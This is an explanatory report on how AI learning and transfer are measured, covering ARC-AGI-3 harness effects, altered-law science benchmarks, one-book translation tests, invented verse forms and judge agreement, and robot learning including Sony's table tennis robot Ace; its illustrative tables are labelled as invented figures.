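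The competition for offline systems shows that a good score doesn't require the largest commercial models. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model and a single graphics card. During the test, it learned only through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. But Frieder had prepared the system for these games, and one selected version used weights from further training on earlier runs. The entry's score is therefore weaker evidence of general learning ability than the same score from an unprepared model.

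The commercial models may have had relevant practice too. The foundation believes that developers' training data covered its earlier puzzles well, and developers could have trained newer models on many invented games. The private games reduce this problem because their rules mostly differ from those of the public games, but they don't eliminate it.

### What the two harnesses measured

OpenAI examined the effect of the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the company expected. Like other reasoning models, Sol works through a problem in private text before it answers. The foundation's harness deleted this text after every move. Sol still had its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has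 4,096 squares, so the record had room for only about 40 pictures. By the later levels, the record of how Sol won the first level could easily have been dropped.

OpenAI kept the private reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). After these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation later found a similar effect when it tested Astra on the semi-private games.

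| Model and games | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Both the model and the harness affected the scores. Sol stayed far below 100% even when it kept its reasoning, and Astra did much better than Sol even with notes alone. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Under the standard harness used for Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%.

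The two rows of the table are not directly comparable because they use different games. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but the foundation's current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description better.

Astra's results at different reasoning settings help explain the gap between the harnesses. With notes alone, its score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum. When it kept its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". A model that keeps its conclusions needs much less reasoning per move because it doesn't have to work out the game again each time. The foundation ran each setting only once, so small differences, such as that between 98.6% and 99.9%,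 may be due to chance.

A low score with the standard harness can therefore mean either that the system didn't learn the game or that it learned the game and then lost what it knew because it wrote poor notes. People in the study kept their thoughts from one move to the next, so the harness that keeps reasoning gives a fairer comparison with them. The standard harness, however, gives every company's model the same conditions, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with notes alone. The foundation now reports both kinds of score.

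According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general harness settings that are open to every customer and were not developed for this test, as long as the results state the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses that were built for the test or contain knowledge of its format.

An early experiment supports this distinction. With a harness that researchers built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader improvement. With its Schema harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games. When Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, the researchers let Fable 5 try it and kept the better result, so 99% is not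 the score of a single first attempt.

### The same kind of game in text

Some of the early difficulty may have come from seeing the games rather than learning them. A person immediately sees a shape on a grid, while a language model may receive the same grid as thousands of colour codes. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, which replaced the grids with short strings of characters and kept the rules as close to the originals as possible.

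Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games in March, completed every level of all five text versions. It needed an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The medians were almost the same, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people, so Gemini's lower average came from a minority of levels on which people took many more steps.

This suggests that the grids made the original games harder for Gemini, but the text versions also differed in other ways. Some of the original puzzles are spatial, so Battleday and colleagues could not reproduce their logic exactly. They also used the best human attempt and the best Gemini run for each game. Most importantly, their basic harness kept Gemini's reasoning between moves. In OpenAI's test, keeping the reasoning and adding compaction nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so keeping the reasoning may also account for part of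 Gemini's success. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original grids with its reasoning kept would help separate the two explanations.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the grid format did not hold models back, because they could solve some of the original games with the right harness. But the harness in its main example let the model use code to pick out and transform information from earlier grids. With that ability, a model may not need to read the whole grid itself, so its success doesn't show that reading the grid was easy.

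### After the test was saturated

ARC Prize described Astra's result as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not call the model AGI. It had said at the launch that reaching the top of the scale would not prove a system was AGI. Every game has a fixed goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Work outside the games often lacks both a fixed goal and repeatable results. A scientist may have to decide which question is worth asking, and an experiment may give a different result the second time.

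The test is also much narrower than the foundation's definition of AGI, which covers any skill that a person can learn. The test covers only skills that a player can learn in about 20 minutes with a few keys and a click. For its next tests, the foundation is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

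## How can learning and transfer be tested in science and language?

In science and language, examiners can use material that is closer to real work than the games in ARC-AGI-3, which are deliberately unlike anything people do outside a test. Examiners can still check most of the answers, because a prediction about an experiment turns out right or wrong, and someone who knows both languages can judge a translation.

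| | Science | Language |
|---|---|---|
| What the system learns | The laws of a simulated world | The words and grammar of an unfamiliar language |
| What it learns from | Its own experiments | A grammar book, a word list and example sentences |
| Examination | Predict new experiments and state the law | Translate new sentences |
| Transfer task | One law changes | One grammar rule changes |
| Control for prior knowledge | Invented or altered laws | Rare or invented languages, or disguised spelling |

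The last row is the hardest to get right, because a model that outputs the law of gravity after three experiments may be reproducing it from its training data rather than inferring it from the results.

### Discovering the rules of an invented world

Jansen and colleagues published an early test of this kind, DiscoveryWorld, in 2024. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 120 scientific tasks in a text-based simulator. DiscoveryWorld scores whether a system completes a task separately from whether it can explain what it found, because a system can sometimes succeed by trial and error without understanding why. Battleday and colleagues criticise such tests for mixing discovery with existing scientific knowledge, or for letting the system pick from a menu of possible discoveries.

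DiG-bench (Discovery in Games) tests discovery through 70 games that don't involve science. Each game appears as a short string of characters, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves start telling the truth once knights outnumber them. Players have limited lives and a limited number of steps for each level, but many games also have a "creative mode" where they can experiment without using up those steps.

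By the third level of one DiG-bench game, the player knows how to build a bridge, but the barrier is now three characters wide and the bridge is too short. In creative mode, the player finds that standing on a "~" makes the bridge three times as long. The player then restarts the level, carries the "~" to the barrier and crosses. This is near transfer, because an earlier rule still works but the player has to combine it with a new one. DiG-bench doesn't test whether learning one game helps with the next.

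Battleday and colleagues ran eight models on all 70 games, mostly once per game. Claude Opus 5 won 50, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 and the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. Each game had at least one human player who beat it on a first attempt, but the players came from academic contacts and puzzle-solving communities, and some games took them more than an hour. Because the human result combines many players' successes, the closest comparison is with the models' combined total of 57 games.

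In the most informative experiment, Gemini won 69 games when told the rules, up from 18 without them. Its main difficulty had therefore been finding the rules rather than using them. AutumnBench, described earlier, does not include this check.

Newer models do better, as GPT-6 Astra did on the 21 public games. Zeng and colleagues found that when Astra used a medium amount of reasoning, the Schema harness also reduced the number of lives Astra lost from 96 to 34, so Astra was making fewer serious mistakes. The 49 private games would be a stronger test.

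### Changing the laws of physics

DiG-bench prevents models from relying on prior knowledge by having little to do with real science. Other researchers alter real laws. In NewtonBench, for example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. According to Wiemann and colleagues, leading models solved roughly 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and even slight measurement noise halved their performance.

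Wiemann and colleagues thought that such tests reveal too much, because the altered law keeps its general form and the system knows which quantities matter. They built 22 simulated worlds with stranger features, such as invisible particles or a force that regularly reverses direction. The system chooses where to place test particles and when to measure them, and sees slightly noisy results. At the end, it submits an explanation and a program that predicts how particles will move. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10% and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model scores the explanation using criteria written by people.

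Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% within five, although its predictions were more accurate than Claude's. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, but its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a law early and then only adjusted the numbers. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments than when they were given the results of randomly chosen ones, while the openly available models gained little from choosing.

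*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) controls for prior knowledge more precisely. Each of its 44 problems has a version with a real law and a version with an altered law. Twenty problems use classic laws, and the rest come from papers published between April 30 and September 15, 2026. A model attempts each version with no observations, with a fixed set of observations, and with experiments it chooses itself.

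The table shows how well GPT-5.6 Sol predicted new results for the recent laws when it had no list of candidate formulas. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the average error equaled the examiners' tolerance.

| What the model received | Real law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| No observations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Four observations chosen in advance | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Experiments of its own choosing | 0.93 | 0.79 |

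The first row serves the same purpose as the unpractised copy in a transfer test. For the classic laws, Sol scored 0.66 without seeing any data, so much of an ordinary score on those laws could come from memory. Using recent laws reduces this problem, and altering them nearly removes it.

Sol could run more than four experiments, so the last row doesn't show that it chose better ones. With at most eight observations, GPT-6 Astra found a sufficiently accurate formula for 65% of the altered recent laws when the examiners chose the observations, and for 31% when it chose them itself.

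A stricter measure requires the exact formula. With four observations, Astra found two-thirds of the classic laws and none of their altered versions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that knowing familiar laws makes it harder to accept unfamiliar ones. That is plausible, but the alterations can also add new terms, which would make a law harder to find from four observations even for someone with no expectations. The strict measure also rejects formulas that predict well but have a different form, and these made up 48% of Astra's failures. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of complexity, examiners could add laws that are as complicated as the altered ones but don't resemble any familiar law.

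In all these tests, the model is told to look for a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that instruction. In its simulated room, LongChang, models can push and throw objects and build tools. Fourteen scenes each have one altered physical law, and one scene has ordinary physics. Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, while 11 other models never did.

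In one scene, a force drives a red ball north but pauses whenever someone pushes or throws an object. When the ball unexpectedly started moving again, Astra postponed its planned experiment to investigate. Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered something similar but continued with its plan. When the researchers told Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%, so part of the difficulty was identifying what to investigate.

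The ordinary scene tests for the opposite mistake. The judge model rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this scene for claiming a false law or giving an unsupported explanation. One DeepSeek model concluded that a grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor, but it had pushed a ball that was already moving.

### A transfer task in science

SciGame has matching real and altered worlds, but a model starts each run with an empty record, so it never studies one version before facing the other. Examiners could turn this into a transfer test in three steps:

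1. The system gets 40 experiments in a world with three invented laws, for how discs attract each other, how a liquid slows them down and how they bounce off walls.
2. It predicts the results of 100 new experiments.
3. The examiners change how attraction weakens with distance. They tell the system that a law may have changed but not which one. After 10 more experiments, it makes 100 more predictions, and only half of these depend on attraction.

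A fresh copy gets only the last 10 experiments. The results might look like this, with invented figures for correct predictions out of 50:

| | Changed law doesn't matter | Changed law matters |
|---|---|---|
| Practised system | 45 | 36 |
| Fresh copy | 21 | 19 |
| Practised system that keeps the old law | 45 | 4 |

The first column shows whether the system kept the knowledge that was still useful, and the second shows whether it revised the rest. A single total would not distinguish between the two. In some runs, the examiners should change nothing, to detect systems that infer a new law even when the old ones still hold.

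A test of far transfer could use the same equation to describe something else, such as how trade between invented towns falls with distance. A system that learned only about discs would do no better than a copy that had skipped the learning phase.

### Learning a language from one book

In language, the best-known test of this kind is Machine Translation from One Book, by Tanzer and colleagues (2024). It uses Kalamang, a language that linguists documented only recently and that has almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The model is given these in its context window and then translates new sentences in both directions.

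The original score, ChrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for translation into Kalamang. The model in the original study scored 45.8, and a linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, later scored 59.1.

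This is weak evidence that a machine learned a language as well as a person did. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the linguist may have learned from them along the way.

They also tested which part of the book helped the model. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations, which make up about four-fifths of the text, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below use ChrF++, a version of ChrF that partly accounts for word order.

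| Material | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Adding the explanations raised scores by 3.6 points in one translation direction and not at all in the other. Aycock and colleagues attribute that gain to vocabulary, because scores rose in line with the share of the test's words that appeared somewhere in the material. They found similar results with Nepali and Guarani. When Shaw and colleagues later tested GPT-4.1 on Kalamang, it scored 56.7 on ChrF with the examples alone and 58.2 with the grammar as well, a difference well within the margin of error.

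Grammar explanations sometimes help. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a model that translated a Manchu phrase as "go to the water" after reading a short grammar passage and, correctly, as "go by water" after reading a fuller one, though this is only one phrase. Aycock and colleagues also found that a summary of Kalamang's grammatical features slightly improved Gemini's ability to tell real sentences from scrambled ones. This kind of translation score is therefore a poor measure of whether a system can learn grammar from an explanation.

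Shaw and colleagues then ran a harder test with Kanuri, an African language with millions of speakers but few digital resources. They wrote new sentences about everyday life and humanitarian work. GPT-4.1 had scored up to 32.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri language course. On the new everyday sentences, it scored 19.2 with a dictionary and examples, while a linguist with a dictionary and the full grammar scored 19.3.

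Native speakers compared these translations with ones by other native speakers. On a scale where 100% means equally good, GPT-4.1 reached at most 15% for fluency and 35% for accuracy, while the linguist reached 12% and 27%. The model matched a human learner, but neither learned to translate well from books.

### Disguised and invented languages

Linguistics olympiads, puzzle contests mainly for school pupils, use much smaller learning phases. Contestants might see a dozen sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the rules and translate a few new sentences. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) explains that the puzzles must be solvable without knowing the language, and that puzzle writers usually choose rare languages so that nobody has an advantage.

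A model may still have seen the language or the puzzle. Examiners can disguise the spelling, as a test called LingOly-TOO does, by replacing letters consistently so that the rules stay the same but the words are harder to recognise. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) also checks for this by removing one example from a puzzle. If the answer depends on that example and the model still gets it right, the model may have guessed or used prior knowledge.

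Examiners can also invent the whole language, but an invented language may still be familiar to a model. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 21 existing constructed languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. Some, such as Interlingua, borrow most of their words from natural languages, while others, such as Kotava, make them up. When translating into English, the openly available models averaged 35.2 on languages with borrowed words and 14.5 on those with made-up words. Word lists also helped more with the made-up words, as one would expect if the models could already guess many of the borrowed ones.

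All these languages have texts online, so a test of learning needs a new language. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) defines new languages in its prompts and asks models for a translation or a short story. In one prompt, language A has no pronouns, while language B has pronouns, including "vf" for "he". Language pairs like this could serve the same purpose as SciGame's real and altered laws.

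The examination should include sentences that can't be translated with a word list alone. Suppose that in an invented language *bado* is "dog", *keta* is "bird" and *miru* is "sees", and that the ending *-n* marks whoever is seen. *Badon keta miru* then means "the bird sees the dog". Someone who knows only the words can't tell who sees whom, and anyone who assumes English word order will answer "the dog sees the bird". That answer would still get a high chrF score, because it contains almost the same characters as the correct one. The examiners should therefore score whether the meaning is right.

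For the transfer task, the examiners announce that *-n* now marks whoever does the seeing. The same sentence now means "the dog sees the bird", and a system that keeps applying the old rule will get it wrong. A test of far transfer could use a second invented language with new words but a similar grammar. If the system learns it from fewer examples than a copy that never learned the first language, it has carried over something more general than vocabulary.

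### Does success with invented material predict success with real material?

Invented material leaves out much of what makes real science and language hard. The worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* contain few particles and no faulty instruments, and those in SciGame have no measurement noise. An invented language has no dialects unless its designer adds them, whereas the Kanuri translators noticed that some of the terms they were given came from different dialects, and they disagreed about which translation sounded most natural.

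*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether this matters. It presents two versions of 118 problems from six sciences. In the real version, a model gets published data and looks for a formula that predicts further data better than existing formulas do. In the invented version, the model experiments in a simulator whose hidden law is a published formula with new terms added, and its score depends on how much of that law it finds.

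The invented terms did stop models from relying on memory to find the complete law. Before the test, the researchers checked which published formulas each model could write down without seeing any data. Models found the published part of the hidden law 92% of the time when every model knew the formula, compared with 61% when none did. But they found the complete law, including the invented terms, only 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they knew the published formula. GPT-6 did best, finding the complete law 42% of the time.

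Across the 14 models, average scores on the two versions correlated at 0.83. The correlation stays at about 0.83 without GPT-4o-mini, which scored far below the rest, so it is not the result of that one weak model. Models that do well with invented laws therefore also tend to do well with real data, though this may partly reflect general skills such as programming.

Within a single model, the link almost disappears. For GPT-6, the correlation between scores on the two versions of the same problem was only 0.06. On one problem, for example, GPT-5.5 beat the published formula with real data but found only the general trend in the invented version. On another, about how materials bend light, it found the whole invented law but did worse than the published formula on real data. The real version also measures accurate prediction, while the invented one measures whether the model finds the correct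 form of the law, which would weaken the correlation even if both relied on the same ability. Invented laws can therefore help to rank models, but they poorly predict which real problems a model will solve.

There seems to be no comparable study for language. The Kanuri results suggest that success with textbook sentences can overstate how well a learner handles ordinary ones, but both kinds of sentence came from a real language. Researchers could test the same models on an invented language and a newly documented real one, with word lists of the same length and the same number of examples, and see whether the models rank in the same order on both.

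## How can learning and transfer be tested in art, sport and social tasks?

A learning phase, an assessment and a transfer task can work in art, sport and social tasks, but examiners need to separate what the system learned from other influences on its results. Unlike a translation or a prediction about a simulated world, a poem can't be checked against a known answer, so its score depends on the judges. The result of a table tennis match depends partly on the players' bodies, and the result of a negotiation depends partly on who else takes part.

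### Learning an unfamiliar verse form

Examiners could test learning and transfer in poetry with an invented verse form. In one such form, each poem has six lines, each line after the first begins with the last word of the line before, and the fifth line contradicts the first. A system would study 12 example poems without being shown the rules, then write ten poems of its own on subjects the examiners choose. For the transfer task, it would write ten more, each as a conversation between two people, a constraint that none of the examples had to meet. The system would have to work out which features define the form and keep them while changing the rest.

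A fresh copy gets the new subjects and the constraint but no examples. The table shows invented results.

| | Poems that follow the form, out of 10 | Judges' average for creativity, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Practised system, original form | 9 | 4.8 |
| Practised system, conversation | 7 | 4.6 |
| Fresh copy, conversation | 0 | 4.5 |

The system learned the form and could usually adapt it, but its creativity scores changed little because it could already write poems that the judges liked about as much. The examiners therefore need both columns. Software can count lines and check the repeated words, though a person may have to decide whether the fifth line contradicts the first. Software should also compare each poem with the 12 examples, because a system could follow the form perfectly by changing a few words in one of them.

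The same plan would work for an invented style of drawing. The examples might show single figures made only of curved lines that never close, and the transfer task might be to draw a crowd in that style.

Burnell and colleagues left creativity off DeepMind's list of faculties partly because people disagree about quality. Their more basic reason was that being both new and good may be a feature of intelligent behaviour in general. An elegant proof, for example, is also new and good. Their list already includes several abilities that creative work requires, such as switching between ways of thinking (an executive function), knowledge of the world (part of memory) and problem solving (a faculty of its own). This is a reasonable case for not treating creativity as a separate faculty, but it doesn't justify leaving art out of the domains, because testers can check whether a machine can learn a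 new verse form without determining which faculties it used.

### How well do judges agree?

The examiners could score creativity with the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in the early 1980s. As *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) explains, experts in the field rate the works independently, each using their own idea of creativity. Other methods break creativity into parts and score each part.

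Amabile's technique doesn't require anyone to define creativity, but it does depend on agreement among judges. If ten poets who haven't spoken to each other put the same poems near the top, they are probably responding to something in the poems. Their average means very little if they all put different poems at the top, so examiners should report how much the judges agreed.

A panel can be reliable even when its members are not. If *r* is the reliability of one judge and *k* is the number of judges, then

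reliability of the panel's average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If each judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, the average of three judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.87. Averaging helps because the judges' individual quirks tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share.

How well people agree depends on what they are judging. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) uses human ratings of short descriptions of unusual uses for objects. The correlation between raters ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, depending on whether they rated originality, surprise or usefulness. People agreed much less about projects from hackathons, events where teams build something in a short time. *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025) measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect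 agreement. In one comparison, two people's novelty ratings had a kappa of only 0.18.

The two results are not directly comparable. Kappa is high only when judges give mostly identical ratings, while a correlation can be high if they put the works in a similar order, which is enough for ranking systems. Still, it makes sense that a whole project is harder to rate than a one-line idea, because one judge may be impressed by the concept and another by how well the project works. Examiners should try out their judges on sample poems before the test and add judges if agreement is low.

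### Can AI systems be the judges?

Expert judges are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, ratings by Qwen3.6-27B correlated at 0.57 to 0.64 with the average of two human raters. This is lower than the agreement between people, though it was close for originality.

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) used a panel of three AI judges to score analogies and blends of different concepts. On one scale, the panel's average had a reliability of 0.67, which by the formula above means about 0.40 for a single judge. One of the researchers then rated 60 items and agreed with the panel's majority on 66% of judgements, and on 75% of those where the panel was unanimous. The ranking of the 21 test-takers hardly changed when the researchers counted only the unanimous judgements. This suggests that disagreements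 within the panel had little effect on the ranking, but it doesn't show that human judges would have produced the same one.

AI judges can do better than people who don't know the field. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, on poems that non-experts had already judged. The models were significantly better at sorting the poems by quality, and they gave similar ratings when they rated the same poems again. This consistency is useful, but ten ratings from one model are not equivalent to ratings from ten experts, because a bias such as overrating rhyme would affect all ten.

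Different models may also share preferences. In the hackathon study, the two AI judges that agreed most about novelty had a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.18 for the two people. The AI judges may have been better, or may have learned similar tastes from similar training data. Only a comparison with experts could show which. For now, AI judges seem suitable for checking whether works follow the rules of a form and for sorting large numbers of works, with human experts rating at least a sample.

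### When the judges know who made the work

Judges may rate a poem differently if they know that a machine wrote it. They may also rate a system's later poems higher because they expect it to improve. The simplest protection is to mix all the poems, including some by people, and remove any sign of who wrote them and when. The researcher who checked the AI panel likewise did not know which model had produced an item or how the panel had rated it.

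Examiners can also measure the bias by showing the same poems to two groups of judges and telling one group that a person wrote them and the other that a machine did. If the average scores were 4.9 and 4.4, the label alone would account for half a point. This effect would be five times the difference between the practised system and the fresh copy on the transfer task in the invented results above.

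Judges can still guess whether a poem was written by a machine when its author is hidden. Examiners can ask for each judge's guess after the rating and check whether poems that judges thought were machine-written scored lower, whoever wrote them. An AI judge might also give higher scores to writing that resembles its own, so it shouldn't be the only judge of a model from the same company.

### Practice, retention and transfer in sport

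Practice scores can be misleading, so researchers who study how people learn movements use a standard three-stage design. People practise a skill, return after a delay for a retention test of that skill without coaching, and then take a transfer test in which something about the task changes.

For example, examiners could give people and robots a table tennis ball with a small weight hidden off-centre, which makes it wobble and bounce oddly:

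1. Everyone tries to return 50 serves, as a pre-test.
2. Everyone practises with 200 more serves and sees where each return lands.
3. The next day, everyone tries to return 50 serves with no feedback.
4. The examiners switch to a ball with a heavier weight and serve 50 more.

A copy of the robot and a separate group of people would take only the last test, without having practised with an off-centre ball.

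Since a wait alone doesn't affect a machine, the robot should train on other tasks between steps 2 and 3.

### How quickly do robots learn new tasks?

Recent robot experiments include most of these stages, though with household tasks instead of sport. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught a two-armed robot 50 new tasks by showing it one video of a person doing each. The robot took 29 seconds on average to acquire a skill. In comparisons with other systems, it attempted each new task 20 times and succeeded in 62% of its attempts, as judged by people.

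The researchers also changed the conditions, which gives a measure of near transfer.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best system with only a written instruction and no video | 17% |
| HOST with one video | 62% |
| Different lighting and colours | 61% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 58% |
| Different surroundings | 56% |
| A person moves an object during the task | 53% |

The first row comes from a different system, so it is not quite the result of an unpractised copy of HOST. Part of the 45-point difference may be due to HOST's design rather than to what it learned from the video.

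HOST also retained its earlier skills well. Among the other systems that could train on 50 demonstrations of each new task, the best reached 56%, after more than four hours of demonstrations and training per task. But after this training, its success rate on seven tasks it could already do fell to 43% of the earlier level. HOST lost almost nothing because learning a task doesn't change its weights. It stores the video and uses it during the task, so deleting the video would also remove the skill.

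The 29 seconds also exclude HOST's earlier training on 193,462 recordings of robot movements from 229 tasks and 5,847 videos of people. According to Chen and colleagues, the new tasks required skills that were absent from this training. Even so, under Chollet's definition, the earlier experience counts against the robot to the extent that it helped.

A much simpler method can also produce good results. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) gave a robot one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks, such as wiping a microwave window or folding a pair of shorts. The demonstrations took 17 hours, or about a minute each. The robot then succeeded in 78% of attempts at these tasks and 68% of attempts at 100 similar tasks that nobody had demonstrated.

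For each attempt, the robot looks for the most similar demonstration, moves its hand to the matching position and replays the recorded movement. It can't combine two demonstrations or correct itself once the movement has started. If it overlooks the spout of a kettle, it may reach for the kettle from the wrong side. The 68% therefore shows that many everyday tasks are similar enough for a recorded movement to work on a new object. A transfer task that requires a movement between two demonstrated ones would better test whether the robot has learned something more general.

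These success rates can't show which robot learns better, because each laboratory used its own robot, tasks and conditions.

Earlier practice can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed to learn a new task. *HABIT* (2026) describes a robot model that first trained on a range of tasks involving people. It then needed only 50 demonstrations of waste sorting to do as well as the same model did with 200 but without the earlier training. On a shelf-cleaning task, it reached 60% with 100 demonstrations, while the model without the earlier training never got above 45%, even with 200. These totals exclude the demonstrations used in the earlier training, which numbered up to 100 per task.

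### A robot that beats professionals

Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony's AI division, shows how hard it is to measure learning from sporting results. Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, reports that in its first published matches, Ace won three of five against elite players and lost both against professionals. Those matches took place in April 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026, Ace won at least once against seven of the eight professionals it faced.

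| Player | Best world ranking | Share of matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 100% |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 100% |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 75%, then 100% |
| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 100% |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 33% |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 100% |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 50% |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 0% |

*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) reports eight wins against nine professionals, probably because it counts Shiomi's two sessions separately. Five of the nine sessions were internal trials without outside umpires, but Ace also beat Hirano, Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi with umpires present.

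Ace had clearly improved, but not only through learning. Sony AI credits the improvement mostly to retraining, which used larger neural networks, better simulations and shots from earlier matches. The company also gave Ace stronger motors in two joints, removed more than 4 kilograms from its body and cut the time it takes to detect the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. These changes all came between the two sets of matches, so the results can't show how much each one contributed.

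Examiners could separate them by running the old and new software on both the old and new bodies. Suppose Ace won these numbers of games out of 100 against the same opponents:

| | Old body | New body |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 30 | 50 |
| New software | 45 | 75 |

In this invented example, the new software adds 15 wins on the old body and 25 on the new one, because stronger motors help a robot more once it has learned to use them. There is therefore no single correct figure for how much of the improvement came from learning, so the examiners should report all four results.

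### Strength, sensors and speed

Ace's body gives it advantages from the start. Mukai and colleagues built it for table tennis because no commercial industrial robot was fast enough. It can swing its racket at 22 metres per second, slightly faster than an elite player's smash, and complete a stroke every 0.8 seconds. Its sensors measure the ball's spin in real time, according to AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026).

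Ace's body affects how much it learns from each shot. The body is symmetrical, with no separate forehand and backhand, so the engineers could mirror every training shot to get a second one. A person who practises a forehand doesn't learn the backhand at the same time. Two robots with the same learning software and the same number of practice shots could therefore improve at different rates because of their shape.

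Human players' physical advantages matter too. Hirano thought Ace might rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with more power or a better serve could break through its defence. The results fit her view, though four men are too few to prove it.

A gain score removes only part of a strong robot's advantage, as the example with the two bodies shows. To compare learning software fairly, examiners could install each program on the same standard robot. To compare robots with people, they could limit the racket's speed and delay the robot's sensor readings to match human reactions. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring response speed separately from the faculties they list, partly because it depends on factors like hardware and network connections. In sport, examiners could likewise measure strength and speed separately and report them alongside the learning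 score.

### What if the system has no body?

Most language models can't play physical sports because they have no body. Examiners could give them zero for sport, leave sport out of their results or test them in a simulation, but these options would measure different things.

A score of zero is fair as a measure of what the system can do today. Someone who wants a robot to coach table tennis has no use for a model without an arm. But a zero would be misleading as a measure of learning, because the system never had a chance to learn. A model that could control a robot very well would also get the same score as one that couldn't control it at all.

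Leaving sport out avoids this mistake, but a system tested only on text could then appear to have no weaknesses in a supposedly broad battery. The results should at least list sport as "not tested".

A simulation gives every system the same body and lets examiners repeat the test easily, but success there doesn't always carry over to a real robot. Ace's engineers searched for good serves in simulation and then had to remove those that failed in reality. They removed far fewer once they varied the ball toss in the simulation.

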